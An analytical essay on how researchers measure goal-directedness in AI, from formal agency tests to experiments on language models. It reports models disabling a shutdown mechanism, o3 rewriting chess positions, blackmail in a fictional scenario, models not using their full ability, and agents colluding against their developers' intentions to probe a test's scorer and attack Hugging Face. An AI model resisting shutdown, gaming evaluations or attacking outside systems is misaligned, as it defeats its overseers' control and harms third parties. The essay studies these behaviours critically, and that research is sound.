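If one description of what someone wants predicts their behaviour better than another, we should be able to measure how much better. AI researchers have been trying to do this since at least 2018, mostly by turning Dennett's ideas into mathematics. They usually write about "goal-directedness" rather than desire, because they mainly want to know whether a trained system is pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

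### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the fact that we can describe any system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that takes inputs to outputs. As an agent, it chooses outputs that serve some goal. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each description. If she starts with no preference between them, then

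P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over its possible goals, and D is the probability if it is a device, averaged over its possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumed that the triangle could react only to its last move and to whatever was in the square ahead. The agent description assumed that it was trying to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach.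 A triangle moving at random was given a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither description predicted its moves well.

Suppose we apply the method to a cloud that we watch for 20 hours. For ten hours its drops are heavy and it rains, and for the other ten they are light and it doesn't. If we describe the cloud as a device and have to learn what it does with each kind of drop, this record has a probability of 1/121 by Orseau and colleagues' formula. If we describe the cloud as wanting to rain, the ten dry hours count as mistakes, and the record has a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. The odds are therefore about 32,000 to one that the cloud is a device.

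But the result depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the only one is the goal we copied earlier from the cloud's behaviour, to rain when the drops are heavy and hold when they are light. The cloud then makes no mistakes, the probability rises to 1/21, and the odds are nearly six to one that it is an agent.

She could give less weight to goals that take longer to state, and Orseau and colleagues discuss weighting every description by the length of the shortest program for it. They point out a difficulty that resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity. A program for a device can contain a program for an agent by adding a fixed length, so she could never favour the agent description by more than a fixed amount, however much behaviour she observed. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They acknowledge that the probability is subjective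 and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

### What if actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water without trying to. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They propose instead to call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

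In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose, and gives it time to learn this. If the mouse then switches to choosing left, it had been choosing right because of where that led.

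The experimenter can also test whether the mouse wants to be on the right-hand square for its own sake by handing out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that went there only for the cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, while one that likes the square will keep adjusting. This test improves on watching what a system heads towards, because it separates means from ends.

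The cloud seems to fail the test, since if we put a roof over the field, it rains on the roof. But some of the rain that reaches a field evaporates and may form new clouds. Draining the field might therefore reduce later rain, as if the cloud were adjusting because its rain no longer kept the soil wet. Kenton and colleagues have a second check for such cases. We keep the roof on, so that rain can't affect the soil, and use a hose to make the soil wetter or drier. The rain may still change, because wet soil gives off vapour. By contrast, a gardener who waters a bed to keep it moist has no reason to respond to the soil once her watering can't reach it. So the cloud responds to wet soil but doesn't rain in order to keep the soil wet.

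This is the most convincing of the formal tests so far, though it excludes many machines. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most policies from reinforcement learning, which no longer adapt once training has stopped. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, think there is a strong case for describing the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

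Kenton presented the work in a 2022 forum post, also called *Discovering Agents*, where Ryan Carey asked what counts as a policy in a physical system, and whether a spinal reflex is one. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that humans would have had different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He was also interested in what he called "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt without evolving again. Swampman would be a proper agent, since he would adapt to changes in the world despite having no history.

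Carey's question matters for a language-model agent. To apply the test, we have to decide which changes count as new information and which count as a new policy, and the definition doesn't settle this. Suppose the agent reads in a note that the command for saving a file now deletes it, and it stops using the command. Its weights haven't changed, so we could say that its policy is the same and only its input is different. We could say the same about a person if her policy is a rule that takes everything she has ever experienced to what she does next.

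### How much better than chance?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score for how goal-directed a system is, whereas Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer. The score measures how much better than chance we could predict the system's actions by supposing that it is optimising a given utility function. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness because their predictions assume as little as possible beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it.

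For a single choice, the prediction takes the same form as the noisily rational person in the last section. The probability of an action a in a situation s is proportional to exp(β × U(a, s)), where U is the utility the action can be expected to bring and β says how reliably the system pursues it. If the system has n possible actions, its score is

max over β of the average of [ log₂ P_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n) ]

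We average over the actions the system actually takes, and for a series of choices we add up the terms. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which. If it turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best choice of β predicts exactly that, and the score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28

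| Probability of turning towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 |

In the top row, a mouse that usually avoids the cheese scores as high as one that usually goes for it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance. Adding the minus sign works, but it assumes that a system that reliably gets less of something doesn't want it, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't establish this.

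The cloud's score depends on the weather and on which goal we use. Suppose that each hour the cloud can either rain or hold, and that the goal is a wet field, so raining is always the better action. If the drops are heavy half the time, the cloud rains half the time, and we can predict its actions from the goal no better than by chance, so it scores 0. In a wet month when the drops are always heavy, it rains every hour and scores 1 bit an hour, the same as a mouse that always gets the cheese. With the copied goal, it scores 1 bit an hour in any weather.

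MacDermott and colleagues warn about the copied goal. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They avoid this by scoring goals that concern only the effects of the actions. This doesn't rule out the high score in the wet month, because a wet field is an effect of rain. The cloud scores high because it faced nothing that called for a different action, whereas the mouse had to change direction when the cheese changed sides. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might help, but leave this to future work.

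### Mazes without cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises several objections involving systems that can't affect the outcome. It argues that every mouse in a maze without cheese counts as pursuing cheese, because wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. A stone that can't move does as well as any stone could. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every route to the black hole is perfect.

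MacDermott and colleagues had already largely answered these objections. They prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't influence. If every policy does equally well, knowing the goal gives us no reason to expect one action over another, so it can't help us predict the system's actions better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may answer the objection about the stone, but say that the black hole case depends on how we formalise it. The theorem covers only models with no causal path from the choice to the outcome, and someone might draw such a path for the black hole. But the proof relies only on every policy having the same expected utility, which is just as true of the black hole.

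They also note that all behaviours in the empty maze are equally goal-directed, since the highest possible score there is 0. This is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed at all by this measure.

But a score of 0 doesn't show that a system has no goal, because the paralysed man who wants a drink also scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say we should treat the score as the evidence about goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide.

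It is harder to decide how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also want the cheese only if it can eat it today. Rajcic and Søgaard say that we can always add another condition to a goal, and that there is no general way to tell a goal with the extra condition from one without it. As with the cat at the mousehole, an experimenter can test any particular condition but not all of them.

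The score is also biased towards narrow goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested a program on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff and a wind. Using natural logarithms, the best policy scored 37.8 for the goal of reaching one particular square. When any of three squares counted, it scored 16.8, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour, the score stayed at about 34. The program always went to the nearest of the three squares, so a goal narrower than its real one described it better. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse can eat the cheese only by reaching its square, it is at least as goal-directed towards reaching the square as towards eating. The goal with the highest score may therefore be only a step towards the system's real goal. Kenton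 and colleagues' test can distinguish such a step from the real goal if the experimenter can break the connection between them.

The last objection concerns agents that respond to each other. If two mice are after the same cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do. When the second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, so an experimenter can use it if the second mouse has steady habits, but not if the mice keep adjusting to each other. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents by assuming that each responds in the best way to the others. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the calculations for such games grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That is a serious practical limit,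 especially for AI agents that work together, but a quantity that is hard to calculate can still be real.

### Looking for goals inside

An investigator who distrusts behaviour could look for goals inside a system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines how goal-directed a policy is by comparing two ways it might have arisen. One version measures how much likelier we are to get the policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it than by picking a policy at random. In another version, one side of the comparison uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations and so require a system to plan further ahead.

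Xu and Rivera tried to extend this to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems with a score for every word fragment of the answer, and others with a score for only one randomly chosen fragment, as an analogue of a sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to identify how a copy had been trained from its activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies scored on ten fragments between the other two groups. Xu and Rivera admit that it is hard to establish which systems really are goal-directed, so they had little to check the classifier against.

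Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems might pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so a classifier trained on some of them may not recognise it in others. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, and only its surroundings make this a search for cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

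That conclusion is too strong. Their classifier read raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's read activations. A network's weights also determine everything it does, so someone could presumably find out which task it had learned by running it on both tasks. The weights contained the information, but the classifier failed to extract it. Xu and Rivera's result is weak for another reason, because their classifier detects how a model was trained. A model scored on one word fragment per answer is not necessarily pursuing a goal any more than a model scored on every fragment is.

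### Is it only a matter of fit?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They think the scores can still be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

Goal-directedness scores do measure fit. MacDermott and colleagues define theirs by how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, and Orseau and colleagues call theirs a relative definition in their title. But fit depends on the system as well as the model. Once we fix the maze, the possible actions and the goal, a mouse that scores 0.28 can't score 1 unless it behaves differently, and two researchers who disagree about its score can't both be right.

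Many legitimate quantities are relative in this way. A train has a speed only relative to something else. The heritability of height is the share of the variation in height in a population that comes from genetic differences, and it would change if everyone began to eat equally well. Geneticists can still measure it, though people often mistake it for a fixed property of height. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends measures of goal-directedness on the same grounds, arguing that they answer the worry about interpretation by making the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks claims about goals are too vague to test, but it doesn't show which candidate is the system's own goal. The paper also says that the relativity of the measure affects which goal we attribute.

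If we know how fast a train and a car are moving relative to the ground, we can work out the train's speed relative to the car, but no similar rule converts the cloud's goal-directedness score of 0 into its score of 1. The methods for measuring goal-directedness also disagree with each other, whereas a mercury thermometer and an electric one agree. A trained Go program that no longer learns would probably count as an agent for Orseau and colleagues and score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but Kenton and colleagues would generally say it isn't an agent unless its training is included. This disagreement seems a bigger problem than the scores being relative, because it suggests that researchers are measuring several different things under one name.

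The newer measures have not brought them together. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) proposes comparing every system with a single ideal agent, which sustains itself by balancing curiosity against power over its surroundings. This avoids choosing a goal for each case, but someone still has to choose the ideal, and a person who wanted only one thing and had no curiosity might be far from it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law about intent. It rates an AI system's purpose on a scale from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for systems that direct themselves in many contexts. The rating depends partly on whether the system resists being redirected, so an assistant that drops its task whenever the user asks might get a low rating, even if it had a very steady goal of doing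 what users ask.

Other recent work examines a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if we could observe everything, design the agent's environments, and count on it to pursue the goal perfectly in all of them. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models, so the paper also examines the model's internal states for information about the goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, presented in 2026, proposes tests in which an investigator intervenes on a system to find out whether it really stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to. We would learn more about the cloud from such a test than from its scores, since a cloud that rains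 every hour for a month may get a perfect score without storing any information about a wet field.

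## What do experiments on language models show about their goals?

A language model may do a task badly because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but doesn't try. Its score on the task alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) by first testing each skill the task requires on its own.

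They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10 per cent. Such errors tend to cancel out, so averaging four readings halves the typical error. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. In another, it only had to state the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used the second task to work out how high the model's towers would be if it measured just as well while building. Its score for goal-directedness was then

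(actual height − random height) / (height at full ability − random height)

Suppose towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16, and they would average 17 if the model made full use of its ability to measure. The model scores 0.5 because it achieves half the possible gain over random picking. A model that measures badly would still score 1 if it made full use of the ability it has.

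Most of the models scored below 1, and every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them, so it had some idea of how to do better. Everitt and colleagues tested whether confusion from the larger task's longer text explained the drop, and found that it didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they remained well below its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

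This is good evidence against the explanation that the models couldn't measure. It does assume that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect that some such assumption is needed. A model that held back effort on both would get too high a score. A model that stops measuring early may also be pursuing something else, since developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the method matters more now than the scores.

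### A map with the goal on it

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B and examined the network's internals. GPT-OSS-20B is a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It received a grid of walls and open squares, written as text, and had to reach a marked square one step at a time.

The model made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. But the researchers found no significant difference when they turned the grid on its side, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal. So the model probably was not relying on a habit such as moving right, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

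The researchers then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, an instruction may not fully determine what a model pursues, even in a very simple task.

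The researchers trained a second, small network to predict, from the model's activations, what was on each square. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and even on the largest grids its best guess for the goal was less than two squares off on average. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the activations. Some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by luck, so it would help to compare this figure with chance. But it suggests that the model often went wrong because it had misplaced something, as a person may walk to a dry tap because they think it works.

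The activations also carried some information about what the model would do next. Before the model began to reason in writing, another decoder could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing.

It is unclear whether this shows a goal inside the model. A map that marks the goal square is closer to a belief than to a desire, since someone with no wish to reach the square could have the same map, and so might a model asked only to describe the grid. A decoded plan is better evidence, but we would also want to know that it helps to produce the moves. The researchers replaced some of the activations with ones from a grid where the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves did not change when they did this in a single layer, only when they did it in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. That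 is not very different from showing it another grid or giving it another answer, and the researchers say that the causal link remains to be established.

### Would you rather have a parrot?

Another way to look for goals is to ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the answers. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and

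P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested chose far more consistently than chance would predict. Their preferences went in circles, such as preferring a parrot to money, money to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot, less than 1 per cent of the time. Random choices would produce circles a quarter of the time, because three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than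 60 per cent of the time.

So the answers are not random, but it is less clear how stable they are. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. This is a sensible way to correct for order bias, but it can also hide how much the order affected the answers. Suppose a model always picks the better outcome when it comes first, but only 20 per cent of the time when it comes second. On average it picks the better outcome 60 per cent of the time, which looks like a mild preference, although the order determined most of its answers. Even a perfectly consistent ranking might be a poor guide to what the model would say if someone phrased the question differently or let it answer "neither".

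Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though the model may deny this preference if asked directly. If a person's ranking of 500 outcomes contradicted her own plain statement, we would want to see what she did when something depended on her choice before trusting the ranking. Nothing happened as a result of GPT-4o's answers, so they don't provide that kind of evidence.

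We also can't tell from consistency whose preferences these are. In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues asked a model from Meta to answer as various American politicians would, and worked out each politician's utilities from the answers. The model evidently didn't have to share a politician's preferences to produce them. A model answering as itself might likewise be producing the preferences that its training text and developers have led it to associate with an AI assistant. Mazeika and colleagues think there is more to the values than this, because they could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. But a model playing a senator would presumably also need to represent the senator's preferences internally.

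### A shutdown in the middle of a task

An experimenter can change a language model's circumstances, as psychologists did with the rats, instead of asking it what it prefers. The change can be as easy as rewriting the model's instructions.

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models had interfered with an attempt to shut them down. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would turn off the machine. Some of them, most often OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown and carried on.

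These models may have wanted to survive, or only to finish the problems, or they may have been unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind reanalysis, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test and changed it one step at a time. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately made the request that would shut it down, out of 1,000 runs of each version.

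| What the model was told | Complied at once (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message came | 7 |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84 |
| In advance, that allowing it came before every other instruction | 100 |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100 |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100 |

The first row overstates how often Gemini refused to be shut down, because the researchers counted any delay as a refusal, and Gemini often only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. In the second row, whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or keep what it had done so far. It also often wrote that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle.

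The last two rows are the most informative. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should resist at least as much when it learns it is about to be replaced, and it should still resist when its work is done. Gemini, o3 and the smaller, related model o4-mini did neither. With no refusals in 1,000 runs, the true rate for that wording is probably below 0.3 per cent. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that these instructions would work everywhere, and it accepts that the models may have a mild preference for survival that this test is too noisy to detect. The models may also have realised that the threat wasn't real.

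These results are evidence against a strong drive to survive, but they don't show whether the models resisted because they were confused or because they were determined to finish the task. A model that was unsure what its user wanted would comply once it got a clear order, but so would a model that cared about finishing the task but cared more about obeying such orders.

Palisade's own tests of the wording suggest that confusion doesn't fully explain the resistance. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade told models that they must allow a shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings and found that they worked less well than its own, which also told the model to keep asking for problems. It added this because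 Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. That misunderstanding would explain a delay, but not why a model actively disabled the shutdown after being told plainly to allow it.

Palisade's later and much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It reports that several of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. Behavior varied greatly between models, and small changes in the instructions affected it. Oddly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions. It is hard to see why a wish to survive would depend on where the instruction appeared.

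By this point the two groups disagreed less than their titles suggest, since Palisade had not claimed that the models were trying to survive for its own sake. The remaining dispute is over how worrying the alternative is. A critic of the reanalysis argued, much as Hinton does, that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, and added that nobody can write an instruction against every such case in advance. One reply was that the experiment shows only that a model with a particular task noticed that a shutdown would stop it, and that the same behaviour would occur without a general tendency to stay in operation. The reply seems right about this experiment, but it doesn't settle what future systems will do.

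Researchers could learn more by training a goal into a model, without instructing it to pursue that goal, and then testing whether it resists a shutdown that would interfere with the goal. If it does, conflicting instructions could not explain the resistance.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. When she saw a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similarly high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded and analysed all of Nim's signing, he found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim used sixteen signs to ask repeatedly for an orange.

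In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of a system's own goals, is repeating mistakes from earlier research on ape language. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

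Summerfield and colleagues' best examples concern experimental controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In another study, researchers reported that models cheated at chess against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of its games. But the researchers also counted as cheating some unexpected moves that may simply have been bad.

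They also suggest changing the story while keeping its structure. For example, an experimenter could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better, and see whether it wavers. If it does, a model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down may also just be responding to conflicting instructions. This control would test whether the model treats shutdown differently from other conflicts between instructions, which anyone who ascribes a wish to survive to it needs to establish. It wouldn't show that resisting shutdown is harmless.

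Some of the later work meets these complaints. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test included a condition with no conflict between goals, and Palisade's larger study can't be called anecdotal. The complaint about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to say a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves enough as if it did, but they don't think most of these studies show that much. That seems fair for a single fictional scenario, such as the one they mention in which a model blackmailed an employee to protect its objective after the scenario's designers had closed off the other ways of reaching it. A defender of that study could say it was only meant to show that such behaviour is possible. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't justify using the result to say how often models will do such things or what they want in general.

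### What were the agents after?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them contacted each other against their developers' intentions. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to play a villain or attack Hugging Face.

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research concluded that the agents they studied seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed the test. They judged that this was the main motive of around 60 per cent of agents, and that around 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. But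 they warn that the motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want those records to learn about the scorer.

Much of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which the investigators had for about 1,300 runs. We should be careful with it because, as Summerfield and colleagues note, researchers disagree about how well such reasoning reflects what produces a model's answers, and models often use a hint without mentioning it. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

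The answers that many of the agents already had are better evidence. These agents had received tasks that a fault in the test made impossible to complete as intended. They had soon found a way to produce answers the test would accept, but they thought the scorer would also check their method and fail them for cheating. An agent in that position gains nothing by stealing the answer, but it could gain a great deal by learning how the scorer works. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. So, as with the cat at the empty mousehole, we can make sense of what the agents did only by mentioning something they got wrong.

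This argument uses the agents' reasoning to establish what they believed, but it doesn't rely on what they said about their motives. It leaves some of their behaviour unexplained. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and joined in the hope of finding something useful to share. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and wrote that they were doing it to help their "peers". One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, and METR notes that they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, so this behaviour may not have been altruistic.

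"Motive" in this report therefore means something like the purpose that best makes sense of what an agent did, given what it wrote and seems to have believed. That is close to what a detective means by the word, and evidence can count against a claim about motive. If the agents had stopped the attack after finding a set of answers, for example, that would have counted against METR's account. The investigators could not change one thing and run the agents again, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95 per cent of them. With access to it, they could have told new agents truthfully that the scorer checked only the answer. Agents that wanted to know about the scorer only in order to pass should then have lost interest in it.

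### The model, the character or the agent?

In these experiments, "the model" may be the wrong thing to ascribe a want to. Developers can run many copies of a trained model at once, all with the same weights. The want might instead belong to a character that a prompt makes the model play, such as a senator or a helpful assistant, or to a prompted agent, which is a single run with its own instructions, tools and record of what it has done so far.

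Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster may threaten people convincingly on stage, but his performance is little evidence of what he wants or how he will behave at home. Similarly, they say, when a model schemes in a fictional scenario, the scheming may not reflect any goal of its own. This warning is useful and fits the experiment with the politicians, but the comparison has limits. We can find out what an actor really wants from his life outside the theatre, while a model produces all its text in response to some prompt. And an actor who really broke into a house while playing a burglar would have committed a burglary. Similarly, when an agent has working tools, it matters less whether the goal belongs to a character, because the character's actions have real effects.

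The Hugging Face incident is a reason to ascribe goals to the individual agents. Nearly all of them ran on the same weights, but each had its own task to pass, and these goals could conflict. One agent promised to run an experiment that would ruin its chances of passing, then tried to put it off, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. If only the underlying model had goals, this disagreement would be hard to describe, because both agents ran on the same model.

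Other tendencies seem to come from the model rather than its prompt. Hundreds of agents with different tasks were willing to help each other, although their tasks didn't include this. The grid-world model went after keys that its prompt gave it no reason to collect. When Everitt and colleagues ranked models by how fully the models used their abilities, the order was roughly the same across tasks. These tendencies need not be goals themselves. Thoroughness, for example, is a way of pursuing whatever goal the prompt sets.

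An experimenter can test whether a tendency belongs to a model or to the character it is playing by changing one while keeping the other and the task the same. If GPT-4o ranked lives the same way when it answered as a doctor, as a judge and as a character with no stated views, the ranking would probably belong to the model. If the ranking changed with each character, it would belong to the characters. The experimenter would have to choose the characters carefully, because a model trained on a lot of text about doctors may give a doctor's answers regardless of what it would otherwise prefer.

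## What depends on which sense of "want" is meant?

Even if an experiment shows that a tendency belongs to a model and not just to the characters it plays, people may still disagree about whether to call it a want. How much this matters depends on what they will use the answer for. An engineer may need to know whether the system is dangerous, a judge whether to hold it liable, and a philosopher whether anyone can wrong it. We can predict quite well when a furnace will come on by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks we can wrong a thermostat.

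### Stockfish and the dictionary

On whether Stockfish wants to win, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "That's between you and your dictionary." They can leave the question open because they use "want" in Soares's behaviourist sense. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the supplement to their book, says that an AI that wants something in this sense may or may not also have feelings.

During a game, whether a program has feelings seems to make no difference to predicting its moves. Meek (2025), in *Computers that want things*, writes that when the Go champion Lee Sedol played the program AlphaGo in 2016, Lee wanted to play, while AlphaGo played because people told it to and cared no more than a rock would. But in the second game AlphaGo made a move so odd that Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and AlphaGo went on to win. Knowing whether AlphaGo cared would not have helped anyone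 predict the move or the win. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend much the same approach as Dennett, asking which move would make the program most likely to win.

In his Hinternet essay, the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu objects that it matters "predictively" whether an AI wants things. He accuses some people who write about AI of first predicting that AI systems will develop malign intentions and then insisting that it is irrelevant whether the systems have intentions at all. He thinks much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if the machines are going to wake up.

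The charge about malice seems unfair to *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, which describes an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. A builder who drains a pond doesn't hate the frogs, but he does have an end, so he comes back with a bigger pump when the pond refills. The prediction that the AI will kill people therefore still depends on the AI having ends, even if it has no malice.

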